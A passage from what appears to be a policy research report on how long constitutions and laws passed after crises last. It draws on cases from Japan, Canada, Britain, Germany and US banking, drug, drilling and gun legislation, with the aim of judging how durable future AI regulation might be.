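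The main fight has been over Article 9, which renounces war and bars Japan from keeping armed forces. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has wanted to revise the constitution since it was founded in 1955. For decades the Socialists held enough seats to deny it the two-thirds majority it needed, and Elkins and colleagues argue that this gave a party that usually lost elections a reason to support the system. They also describe how the public enforced the rules in 1960, after Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while opposition members were absent. Huge protests followed and Kishi resigned, although the treaty survived.

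Elkins and colleagues thought in 2008 that this arrangement had broken down. The Socialists had collapsed, the new main opposition party was drafting its own proposals for revision, and an amendment seemed likely within a few years. Eighteen years later, Japan still has not amended its constitution. The Socialists' blocking minority may explain the first few decades, but something else has preserved the text since. Perhaps governments rarely need to amend it. Gluck cites a legal scholar's argument that the constitution is short and general enough for ordinary laws and new interpretations to make most of the needed changes.

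Article 9 supports that explanation. Japan has had Self-Defense Forces since 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the article to allow limited military help for allies under attack. The limit has therefore loosened although the text has never been amended. Sakaiya (2026) writes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that voters broadly support the government's military build-up but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. Gordon's marriage clause has also had less effect than its wording suggests, since the Supreme Court twice upheld a law that made married couples share a surname, which was nearly always the husband's.

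A first amendment to Japan's constitution is closer now than it was in 2008. Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet* reported that the LDP won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026, the first time since the war that one party had held two-thirds of them. But the ruling coalition lacks even a simple majority in the upper house, and its two parties disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep the wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on armed forces. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by February 2027, but Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reported no notable progress towards a draft.

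The text still has defenders. Opposition parties have resisted in parliament, and about 14,000 people demonstrated outside the building in November, on the anniversary of the text's promulgation, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). Xinhua is the state news agency of China, which opposes Japanese rearmament.

### Canada's Charter and its override

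Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, when the British Parliament gave Canada the power to amend its own constitution. Canada's political order had not broken down, but the period was not entirely calm, because Quebec had held a referendum on sovereignty two years earlier. A parliamentary committee received submissions from about 1,200 people and groups. Women's organisations campaigned successfully for section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women. Quebec's government refused to sign the final deal. *Safety Valve for Canadian Unity* argues that many people in Quebec see the 1982 settlement as illegitimate because neither their National Assembly nor a referendum approved it.

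Several provincial premiers distrusted judges and agreed to the Charter only in return for section 33, known as the notwithstanding clause. It lets a legislature declare that a law will operate despite Charter guarantees such as free expression, freedom of religion, equality and a fair trial. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures cannot use the clause to override the right to vote or the right to minority-language schooling.

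Quebec's government attached the override to all its laws until 1985 as a protest. Governments elsewhere seldom used it because they feared that voters would punish them, according to Louis-Philippe Lampron, a law professor interviewed in CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*. That reluctance has faded, and the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a campaigning legal group, dates the more frequent use to 2017. In 2019 Quebec used the override to shield Bill 21, a law that bans teachers, police officers, judges and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Koshan's *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta* describes how Alberta used it four times within a month in late 2025, once to end a teachers' strike and three times to protect laws that restrict the rights of transgender young people.

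Canada's Supreme Court upheld most of Bill 21 on 27 November 2026. All seven judges agreed that Quebec had used the override validly. Four held that courts may still declare that a shielded law violates rights, even though the law stays in force, according to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026). The other three disagreed, and the court issued no declaration about Bill 21. Justice Sheilah Martin, one of the four, saw no need for one because she would have struck down the ban itself under section 28. By four votes to three, the court decided that section 28, which women's groups had won in 1981, only guides how judges interpret other rights, so it did not help Muslim women who wear headscarves at work.

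The ruling leaves voters as the main check on the override. Quebec renewed Bill 21's protection in 2024 and must decide whether to renew it again in 2029. Lampron objected in CityNews' *Quebec's Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026) that elections offer little to minorities because they are minorities. Quebec's voters have just elected the Parti Québécois, which promised to extend the restrictions on religion, as The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reported. The court may still limit the override in later cases, since three judges held that a government cannot use it to extinguish a right permanently.

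A well-organised group can sometimes defeat an override before the five years are up. In 2022, Ontario used one to impose a contract on about 55,000 school support workers and ban them from striking. They walked out anyway, other unions prepared to join them, and the government promised within days to repeal the law. Three years later, Alberta's teachers faced a similar law after 89.5% of them had voted against the deal it imposed. They went back to work and sued. Both groups had a union, so having one was not enough to defeat an override. Weingast's theory would explain the different outcomes by what each group expected other unions to do, but the two provinces also have different politics, and two strikes are too few to show which explanation is right.

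Canada has made only two small changes to the Charter's text, and neither weakened it, so the text has lasted very well. The Charter's protection has weakened in practice without any crisis, as governments in several provinces found that using the override clause did them less political damage than they had feared. Quebec's exclusion in 1982 may help explain why it has used the clause most, but Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario all agreed to the Charter and now use the clause too.

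### The UK Human Rights Act

Parliament passed Britain's Human Rights Act in 1998, a year after the Labour Party had promised it in an election manifesto, and could repeal it at any time by a simple majority. The Act lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts. Judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament that violates those rights, but they can declare it incompatible with them. They have done so several dozen times, and governments have usually changed the law in response.

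Conservative politicians have tried to replace the Act for most of its life. A commission that the coalition government set up in 2011 could not agree on a replacement. The Conservatives won the 2015 election promising to repeal the Act, but did not publish a bill until 2022 and withdrew it a year later. In 2024 they disapplied parts of the Act for a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, which the next government abandoned. The Conservatives and Reform UK have both promised to repeal the Act and leave the Convention if they win the next election.

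Repeal has been difficult partly because so much else depends on the Act. Repeal would leave Britain bound by the Convention, so people who could no longer enforce their rights at home would take more cases to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland commits Britain to making the Convention enforceable in the courts there, and the laws that created the Scottish and Welsh parliaments rely on the same rights. This looks like policy feedback, in which later arrangements make an ordinary law hard to remove.

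The Act is also partly a product of rupture, because the rights in it come from a convention that European governments wrote in response to fascism and war. If the Act has lasted because Britain is bound by that convention, its survival is partly due to a post-rupture reform. Its history therefore suggests that a charter can survive without entrenchment, but it is weaker evidence that adopting a charter in calm times makes it last.

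### Two German amendments

Two recent changes to the Basic Law can be compared more closely, because both needed the same two-thirds votes. In 2009, after the financial crisis, Germany added a "debt brake" that limited the federal government's annual borrowing to 0.35% of national income, after adjusting for the economic cycle, and barred the states from such borrowing from 2020. In December 2024, Germany moved the basic rules for its Constitutional Court into the Basic Law, including the number of judges and their single twelve-year terms. Until then, a simple majority in parliament could have changed many of these rules. Germany had suffered no rupture, but its politicians had watched governments in Hungary and Poland take control of their constitutional courts.

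The debt brake lasted about sixteen years before parliament substantially loosened it. Parliament had already used an emergency exception to suspend the limit for four years, during the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In March 2025 it exempted most defence spending, let the states borrow again and allowed a separate 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects. The outgoing parliament passed these changes after an election, because parties that might have blocked them would hold more than a third of the seats in the new parliament. A two-thirds requirement can delay a change, but politicians may still pass it at a time when they have the votes.

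The protection of the court is still intact, but it is only two years old, and the debt brake was also intact at that age. A limit on borrowing restricts every government that wants to spend more or tax less, while a fixed term for judges barely restricts a government unless it wants to control the court. A commission had also begun work on the debt brake's reform of public finances in 2007, before the worst of the crisis, so the crisis was not the reform's only origin. The comparison gives no reason to think that the financial crisis made the debt brake stronger or weaker.

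### Which explanations the cases support

Participation in the drafting explains these outcomes poorly. Elected assemblies wrote both the Weimar constitution, which restrained governments for less than fifteen years, and the Tunisian one, which did so for less than eight. West Germans and Japanese had much less say in their constitutions, which have lasted. Whether people and parties later come to accept a charter may matter more, as when the Japanese left adopted as its own a text that Americans had written and conservatives hated.

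Legal entrenchment also protects constitutional provisions less than drafters hope. It kept the Reconstruction Amendments in the US Constitution, but Southern states ignored them, and it did not save Tunisia's constitution. The best evidence for entrenchment comes from Japan, where the Socialists could block changes to Article 9 only because amendments needed a two-thirds majority. Even there, governments changed the article's meaning without amending it.

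The cases best support the view that a charter needs someone able and willing to enforce it. This reasoning can become circular, since historians can always find defenders of a charter that survived, so changes within one country are better evidence. Black voter registration in the American South rose and fell with federal enforcement while the text stayed the same, and German unions defended the Weimar republic in 1920 but not in 1932.

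We cannot tell from these cases how much of West Germany's and Japan's success came from their constitutions. Both countries were under foreign occupation when their constitutions were written, and American forces stayed on under later alliances. Both economies then grew very fast for about two decades. Elkins and colleagues add that Japan had already built a strong national state and had some experience of democracy in the 1920s, and Germany had similar advantages. The Weimar Republic went through hyperinflation and a depression, Tunisia's economy stagnated, and neither democracy had an ally committed to preserving it. Any of these differences could explain much of the contrast.

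Other countries show that none of these conditions is essential. Spain and Portugal wrote lasting constitutions without a foreign occupation after their dictatorships ended in the 1970s, though both later joined the European Community and became much richer. India, by contrast, was very poor and outside both Cold War blocs when its constitution took effect in 1950, soon after independence and the mass killings of Partition. That constitution is still in force, despite more than a hundred amendments and the emergency of the 1970s.

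The two charters adopted in calmer times come from Canada and Britain, which were already rich, stable democracies, and reforms of many kinds last in such countries. A fairer test of calm adoption would need charters from poor or unstable countries that were not in crisis at the time. Those are hard to find because governments there seldom accept new limits unless something forces them to.

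## What statistics on ordinary laws show about crisis legislation

Most AI rules are ordinary statutes, so the history of other statutes is a better guide to how long they might last than that of constitutions or rights charters. American banking laws passed around financial crises contain more regulation than other banking laws, and regulators seem to add more rules after them. Researchers have also found several conditions that make legislators more likely to amend or repeal a law. But none of these studies directly compares how long crisis laws and other laws last, so the evidence on durability is indirect.

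### Twenty-five banking laws

Romano tested part of the iron law, the theory that each financial crisis adds new rules to the old ones. The test covers 25 American banking statutes from 1927 to 2010, taken from a list of important banking laws by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Romano left out laws that apply to businesses in general, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting.

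Economists have identified three modern American banking crises: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91) and the global financial crisis (2007–10). Romano classed a statute as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of these crises or within two years after it ended. Ten of the 25 statutes met that definition.

Romano found that Congress passed at least one of the 25 statutes in 10 of the 21 years that count as crisis years, but in only 12 of the other 63. The difference is statistically significant. A runs test, which checks whether events cluster more than they would by chance, also showed that the crisis-driven statutes were clustered and the others were not. The runs test result means little by itself, because the definition already confines crisis-driven statutes to three periods.

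The definition depends on when Congress passed a law, not why. The Garn-St Germain Act of 1982, for example, counts as an ordinary-time law because the savings and loan crisis officially starts in 1984. Yet Congress passed it partly to help savings and loans that high interest rates had already pushed into heavy losses.

### How much regulation the laws contained

To measure the content of each statute, Romano counted restrictive words, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", which usually impose a duty or a ban. A second count covered conditional words, such as "if", "unless" and "except". This measure of complexity comes from software engineering, where each condition in a program creates another path that the program can take. Romano then made the restrictive and conditional counts for federal banking regulations, to see how much they grew after each statute:

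| Average | Crisis-driven statutes | Other statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words in the statute | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words in the statute | 612 | 218 |
| Growth in restrictive words in regulations, first year | 17% | 3% |
| Growth in restrictive words in regulations, first two years | 26% | 10% |

Word counts are a crude measure. A longer law will usually have more of both kinds of word, and a short law can give an agency sweeping powers. With only ten crisis-driven statutes, one very long law, such as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 at about 850 pages, can also raise the average a lot. However, Romano points out that counts of restrictive words in regulations rise and fall with an independent measure based on what companies spend on compliance staff.

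Legislators who know they don't yet understand a crisis could pass a general law and leave the details to agencies, which have years to write the rules. Romano checked for this by scoring how much discretion each statute gave agencies. Crisis-driven statutes averaged 0.34 and the others 0.18, out of a maximum of 1. The difference was not statistically significant, and scores were available for only 20 statutes.

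The growth figures in the table are less reliable than the counts for the statutes themselves. Romano had to drop statutes that Congress passed too close together, which left six crisis-driven statutes for the one-year comparison and five for the two-year one. The differences in percentage growth were mostly significant, but the differences in the number of words added were not. A separate regression analysis found the reverse, and Romano has no explanation for this. Romano still finds the results credible because the other tests' results are consistent with them, but this is only partly reassuring, since all the tests rely on the same three crises.

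### The savings and loan crisis

Romano measured the growth of restrictive words in banking regulations around three financial crises, from the start of each crisis until two years after the last statute that responded to it. The number of these words grew by about 12% a year around the Great Depression and 11% around the global financial crisis, but by only 2.4% around the savings and loan crisis.

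The damage and the amount of legislation don't explain the difference. More than 2,000 institutions failed in the savings and loan crisis, compared with fewer than 500 in the global financial crisis, and the government spent more dealing with them. Congress passed six of the ten crisis-driven statutes in response to the savings and loan crisis. But the failures were concentrated in a few regions, and the recession lasted 8 months, compared with 18 in the global financial crisis and 43 in the Depression. Unlike the other two crises, the savings and loan crisis also had no stock market crash by the definition Romano uses, a cumulative loss of at least 25% after inflation.

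Romano's most promising explanation is political. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency when the Depression statutes and Dodd-Frank passed, whereas all but the last of the savings and loan statutes passed under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. But Democrats also controlled both branches in 1950–52 and 1994, when Congress passed banking laws outside a crisis, and those laws mostly did not bring a surge in regulation. Perhaps a surge requires both a crisis and a united government that favours regulation, though three crises are too few to be confident of this.

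Regulators can also add many rules without a crisis. Between 1961 and 1976, the number of restrictive words in banking regulations grew by about 10% a year, nearly as fast as after the global financial crisis, although Congress passed only one of the 25 statutes in that period.

### Does more regulation mean lasting regulation?

Romano measured how much regulation follows a law, not how long the law lasts. The closest evidence on durability is the total number of restrictive words in banking regulation, which rose from 363 in 1929 to 29,288 in 2007. The largest fall came in the late 1990s, around the time of several deregulatory laws, but the total passed its earlier peak within three years of the low point of that fall. Romano considers this evidence against Coffee's regulatory sine curve.

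However, the total number of restrictive words can rise even as particular rules disappear. Suppose a crisis law leads to regulations with 1,000 restrictive words, and over the next ten years regulators delete 600 of them and add 900 on unrelated subjects. The total has risen by 300, but most of the rules that came from the crisis are gone. Romano's data also end in 2015, before Congress loosened parts of Dodd-Frank. Coffee's theory is partly about agencies bringing fewer cases, which a count of words in regulations doesn't measure.

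Romano therefore assumes that crisis laws persist, relying on other people's research. Congress has little time for floor debate, so its members prefer to move on from subjects they think they have dealt with. In laboratory experiments, people choose an option more often when it is presented as the status quo, and Romano expects regulators to have the same bias. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* makes a similar claim about American policy in general, that changes made in haste during emergencies tend to become entrenched. Both arguments are plausible, but researchers would have to follow individual laws to test them.

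### Do financial laws pass only in crises?

Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, used a different list of laws and reached a different conclusion. They ranked laws by citations, much as search engines rank web pages by links, and tested the common belief that Congress passes major financial legislation only in a crisis. The belief fitted securities laws well, as Coffee would expect, but banking laws much less well. They therefore advise reformers not to wait for a crisis to try to change banking law.

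Romano considers their list unsuitable for testing the iron law. But the two results are easier to reconcile than that dispute suggests, because a crisis can make legislation much more likely without being necessary for it. In Romano's own data, Congress passed ten important banking laws in 21 crisis years and fifteen in 63 other years. The annual rate was twice as high in crisis years, but 60% of the laws were passed at other times.

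*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) also rejects both the view that Congress legislates on finance only when activists exploit a crisis and the opposite view that entrenched interest groups design these laws with little input from anyone else.

### What leads legislators to amend or repeal a law

Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend a significant law if it had passed under divided government, meaning that no single party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Amendment was also more likely if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically when the law passed. They argue that a strong, unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later changes, while a diverse coalition has to compromise. This goes against the common intuition that a law lasts longer if both sides helped write it.

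That advantage may not last. *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) reviews earlier American research, which found that Congress was less likely to change laws passed under unified government than those passed under divided government, but only for the first few years. After that, it was more likely to change them.

In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and reference works for major outright repeals between 1877 and 2012. They found 89, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress, and used survival analysis to estimate what makes a repeal more likely.

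Laws were most likely to be repealed when a party whose members agreed on policy took control of Congress after many years in the minority, as Republicans did in 1995. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity at that point raised the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. Unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for a decade, presumably because it had already repealed the laws it most disliked.

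Repeal also became more likely as the coalition that had passed a law lost seats, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart. Disagreement between the chambers therefore seems to make later amendment more likely if it occurs while Congress is writing a law, but to make repeal harder once the law is in force. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed.

A law can survive long-standing opposition if its opponents disagree about what to do. Republicans held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, between 2013 and 2016. They won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in the 2016 election but failed to repeal the law the next year. In *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead attribute the failure to divisions within the party.

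These findings suggest that the politics around a crisis law may affect how long it lasts more than the crisis does. The savings and loan statutes and Dodd-Frank all followed a crisis, but most of the savings and loan statutes passed under divided government and Dodd-Frank passed under unified government, so Maltzman and Shipan's results imply different prospects for them. An AI law that one party passed after an incident might be safe for years, then be in most danger when the other party returned to power united against it. If an incident persuaded both parties to support the law, there might never be a majority for repealing it.

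### When an amendment is a repair

Amendments are far more common than major repeals, so they give researchers more data, but an amendment can strengthen a law or weaken it. Congress did both to the Banking Act of 1933. The act created the FDIC as a temporary agency, and Congress made it permanent in 1935. The act also separated commercial from investment banking, in provisions known as Glass-Steagall, and Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1999.

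The same act could therefore have three lifespans. It lasted two years if we treat the changes of 1935 as its end, although they secured one of its most important reforms. It lasted 66 years if we count until the repeal of the main Glass-Steagall restrictions. If we follow deposit insurance, it is still in force after more than ninety years.

Some amendments weaken parts of a law and strengthen others. The EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act, for example, postponed the high-risk rules but also added a new ban. A study that recorded this as one amendment would miss the difference, so researchers need to classify each change separately. They could record whether it covers more or fewer companies, makes duties stricter or looser, and brings deadlines forward or pushes them back. They could also record who voted for the amendment, because it is more likely to be a repair if the law's original supporters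 back it and its original opponents vote against it.

Repeated amendment is also hard to interpret. Brenner and Fazekas argue that a single change may correct a law that did not work as planned, while frequent changes are more likely to come from new majorities pursuing their own preferences. This may be less true of laws on fast-moving technologies. For example, an AI law that sets a computing-power threshold might need frequent updates to keep covering the same kinds of systems.

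### Longer laws, passed faster

Crisis laws differ from other laws in ways that could affect how often legislators amend them. *Patterns of Lawmaking*, a dissertation on 11,584 laws that the US Congress passed over more than four decades, found that Congress passes laws faster during crises and that those laws are longer. It attributes this to pressure from voters to act and to legislators using the opportunity to attach other proposals. The results are "Christmas tree laws", which carry many policies at once, including some that serve the legislators' own constituencies.

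Brenner and Fazekas' European data suggest that a law's length matters more than the speed of its passage for how soon it is amended. They followed more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate of first amendment. Each additional 10,000 words went with a rate about 8% higher. Laws that had spent longer in parliament were, if anything, slightly more likely to be amended. This doesn't show that haste is harmless, because parliaments take longer over controversial bills, which later majorities have more reason to change.

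The study mainly examined impact assessments, in which officials estimate a proposed law's costs and benefits before it passes. Laws with a published assessment were amended for the first time at a rate 32% to 42% lower than other laws, depending on which other factors the model included. For repeated amendments, the rate was 28% to 50% lower. The model predicted the largest benefit from assessments when political power shifted after a law passed.

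The assessments may not have caused the difference. Governments choose which laws to assess, and they may take more care over those laws in other ways. They may also skip the assessment when they are in a hurry, so part of the apparent benefit could come from passing laws calmly rather than in an emergency. Assessments also varied widely in quality, and some governments published them much more often than others. About 48% of the British observations had an assessment, compared with 2.5% of the Hungarian ones.

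Brenner and Fazekas also found that parliaments amended laws more often when the economy was growing slowly. Their model measures growth during a law's life, not when parliament passed it, so the finding suggests that legislators change existing laws more often in bad times, regardless of when they were passed. It doesn't show that laws passed in a crisis are more fragile. A crisis might bring new AI rules while making older ones less stable.

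### Policies that barely passed

A law can last without making much difference if legislators would have passed something similar a few years later anyway. *How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of their own research, addresses this with a method called regression discontinuity. It compares policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed in more than 800 American state referendums since 1900. All the votes were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The two groups of policies should be similar on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the vote.

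A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually passed did so in the first few decades. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern, though Congress often passed a weaker version of a bill that had failed.

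The economist's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention to a policy after the vote. Policies showed no sign of creating their own support, which is evidence against policy feedback, at least for this kind of law. If the explanation is right, a fall in public attention after an AI incident could help a new law avoid repeal but also make its enforcement easier to neglect.

But policies that had received more news coverage before the vote didn't last as long, nor did those that directly affected more people, though the difference was modest. Both findings are relevant here because a reform that follows a serious incident is likely to have had heavy coverage, and a broad AI law would affect many people. A policy's expected effect on public finances did not predict how long it would last.

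### How to compare crisis laws with other laws

Researchers could directly compare how long crisis laws and other laws last. They would first need a list of important laws chosen without regard to whether those laws survived. They would then have to decide whether a crisis prompted each law, using evidence such as committee reports and debates as well as dates. The people making that decision should not know what happened to the law later.

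A study comparing crisis laws with ordinary laws would need to record how each law or provision ended. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) points out that the overwhelming majority of statutes Congress passes contain clauses limiting how long they last. If crisis laws contain these sunset clauses more often than other laws, counting expiry as repeal would make crisis laws look more likely to be repealed than they are. The study would therefore need separate estimates for repeal, weakening amendment, expiry and being struck down by a court.

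The hazard for each kind of ending could then follow a Cox model:

h(*t*) = h₀(*t*) × exp(*b* × crisis + effects of other factors)

Here h₀(*t*) is the ordinary hazard at age *t*, and "crisis" is 1 for a crisis law and 0 for any other. The hazard ratio for crisis laws is exp(*b*). The other factors should include the law's subject, its length, whether government was divided when it passed, and later changes in party control.

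If 40% of the laws in the study were crisis laws, a standard formula implies that researchers would need about 70 laws that had ended to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled hazard, and about 200 to detect one that was 50% higher. Romano's 25 statutes are far too few. With Ragusa and Birkhead's 89 repeals, researchers might detect a very large difference but would probably miss a moderate one. Brenner and Fazekas' fullest model includes 543 first amendments, enough on the same assumptions to detect a difference of about 30% in the hazard of first amendment. Their laws also span the 2008 financial crisis, so researchers could start by labeling the crisis laws in that data.

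Even a large study of this kind would face the selection problem, because proposals that would have failed in ordinary times can pass after a crisis. The close referendums could help reduce this problem, because every policy in that study had nearly the same level of support on the day of the vote. Researchers could separate the votes that followed a serious incident from the rest, and compare how much narrowly passing a policy raised its chance of being in force twenty years later in each group. If the increase was 40 percentage points in ordinary times but only 20 after an incident, that would be good evidence that the effects of reforms passed after incidents wear off sooner. However, few states are likely to have held close votes on safety rules soon after a disaster.

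## What became of safety, finance and privacy laws passed after disasters

Many famous post-disaster laws began as proposals that were stuck in a legislature when the disaster happened. Their later histories vary much more than their origins. Congress has kept the American drug approval laws for decades and mostly strengthened them. It loosened its main banking law eight years after passing it, and it let a ban on some semi-automatic guns expire on the date it had originally set.

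### Drug approval in the United States

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company checked the mixture's flavour but not its safety. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children. The law did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had labelled the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

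A bill to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938 with an added requirement, prompted directly by the disaster, that companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could sell the drug if officials did not object within 60 days.

That rule mattered in 1960, when another company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly sent the application back, restarting the 60 days each time. Doctors in Europe and Australia then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. About 10,000 babies worldwide had them, but the United States had only around twenty known cases, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors.

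Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble. Newspapers told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a version of the bill without a dissenting vote. This version dropped Kefauver's plan to make companies license their patents to competitors, but it required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The effectiveness requirement did not closely match the thalidomide case, which was about safety, but it has lasted as well as the safety requirement.

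The FDA also applied the new test to drugs it had cleared since 1938. It found that more than 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products lacked good evidence that they worked.

Requiring approval before sale meant that companies, rather than the government, had to act first. Under the 1906 law, the government had to find a bad drug on the market and prove a violation in court. Since 1938, officials have reviewed each new drug before it is sold, and since 1962 a company has earned nothing from a new drug until they approve it. Companies' applications also keep the FDA in this role long after the public has forgotten the disaster that created it.

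This makes the regulator's budget unusually hard to cut. If Congress cuts the staff who review drug applications, companies wait longer to sell their products, whereas cutting the inspectors who look for violations of a ban gives companies less to worry about. In 1992 the industry accepted fees to pay for more reviewers in return for faster decisions. The fee programme expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times.

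Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the system. A firm that has paid for large trials does not want to compete with untested products, and doctors are more willing to prescribe a drug that the FDA has approved. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's reputation is a large part of its power, because companies and doctors act on what they expect it to do.

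Congress and the FDA have still loosened some of the rules. Since 1992 the agency has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow, partly because AIDS activists demanded faster access. In 1994, after a campaign by manufacturers and their customers, Congress confirmed that companies could sell dietary supplements without proving that the products work. A law's long survival also doesn't prove that it is good policy. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 after it, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained.

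### Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It set stricter standards for large banks, routed much of the derivatives trade through central clearing houses, and limited banks' trading on their own account. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other loans.

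Most of the statute is still in force, but its opponents have taken out pieces of it:

- In December 2014 Congress removed most of a provision that would have made banks move riskier derivatives into separate companies without deposit insurance. The change was part of a spending bill that Congress needed to pass to keep the government open, and Citigroup's lobbyists had largely written the wording.
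- In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to dismantle much of the act, but the Senate never took up that bill.
- In May 2018 Congress passed a narrower law with some Democratic support. Dodd-Frank had applied the stricter standards automatically to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law raised the line to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, decide which of the rules should apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

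Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the looser rules it had written after the 2018 law and its less assertive approach had made the bank harder to supervise. Even after this serious incident, Congress did not restore the old threshold.

The consumer bureau has been weakened more in practice than in law. Its founders had tried to protect its budget by having the Federal Reserve fund it, without yearly approval from Congress. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

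Some parts of Dodd-Frank were never implemented. The act required regulators to write a rule on bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks, and fifteen years later they had not finished it. A count of surviving provisions would still include this one because it remains law.

Coffee and Romano disagree about which firms want weaker rules, and these changes offer some evidence. Romano expects large banks to lobby less for repeal once they have paid to comply. The 2018 law fits this fairly well, since most of the relief went to small and medium-sized banks while the largest remained under stricter standards. The 2014 change does not fit, because the derivatives business belonged mainly to a few of the largest banks. Both accounts may be partly right about the same statute, since perhaps big firms accept rules that burden their rivals more than themselves but fight rules that threaten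 a profitable line of business.

### Drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The agency responsible for offshore safety also collected the government's oil income, which gave it a reason to favour production. Within a month the interior secretary ordered it split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

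After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the House passed a safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it, so the government relied on powers it already had. It issued emergency drilling rules that autumn. The main rule on well control, which covers blowout preventers (valves meant to seal a well in an emergency), was not issued until April 2016, six years after the explosion and nine months before a change of president.

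The Trump administration revised the well control rule in 2019. It kept about four-fifths of the provisions but, among other changes, dropped the requirement that inspectors who certify safety equipment come from government-approved organisations. The Biden administration tightened parts of the rule again in 2023, and gave companies 90 days instead of 120 to start investigating failed equipment. In 2025 the second Trump administration relaxed a separate offshore limit on drawing oil through one well from reservoirs at different pressures.

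None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. To change a rule, an agency has to publish a proposal, consider comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court, which usually takes a year or more. This process can slow an administration down but not stop one that persists. The rules have moved back and forth within a fairly narrow range, without the steady decline that Coffee's sine curve would suggest.

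Congress did pass one lasting statute after the spill. The RESTORE Act of 2012 sends 80% of the water pollution fines from the disaster to the Gulf states and to projects there. Members from both parties in those states wanted the money, and no industry stood to lose from how the government divided it. The companies also made a lasting change by building equipment to cap and contain deep-water blowouts. They keep it ready on the coast because the government will not let them drill in deep water unless they can show they have access to it.

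### Two laws with an end date

In July 1993 a gunman killed eight people at an office building in San Francisco. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California then proposed a national ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic guns, an idea that had circulated in Congress since a school shooting in her state four years earlier. The House approved the ban by two votes in May 1994, and it became law that September as part of a large crime bill. Its sponsors had accepted a sunset clause to win enough votes, so the ban would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

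The clause decided the outcome because supporters needed a majority to extend the ban when it was due to expire, whereas opponents had earlier needed one to repeal it. In 1996 the House voted for repeal, but the Senate did not act, so the ban survived. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban by ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Senators then rejected the whole bill, the House did not vote on an extension, and the ban expired in September.

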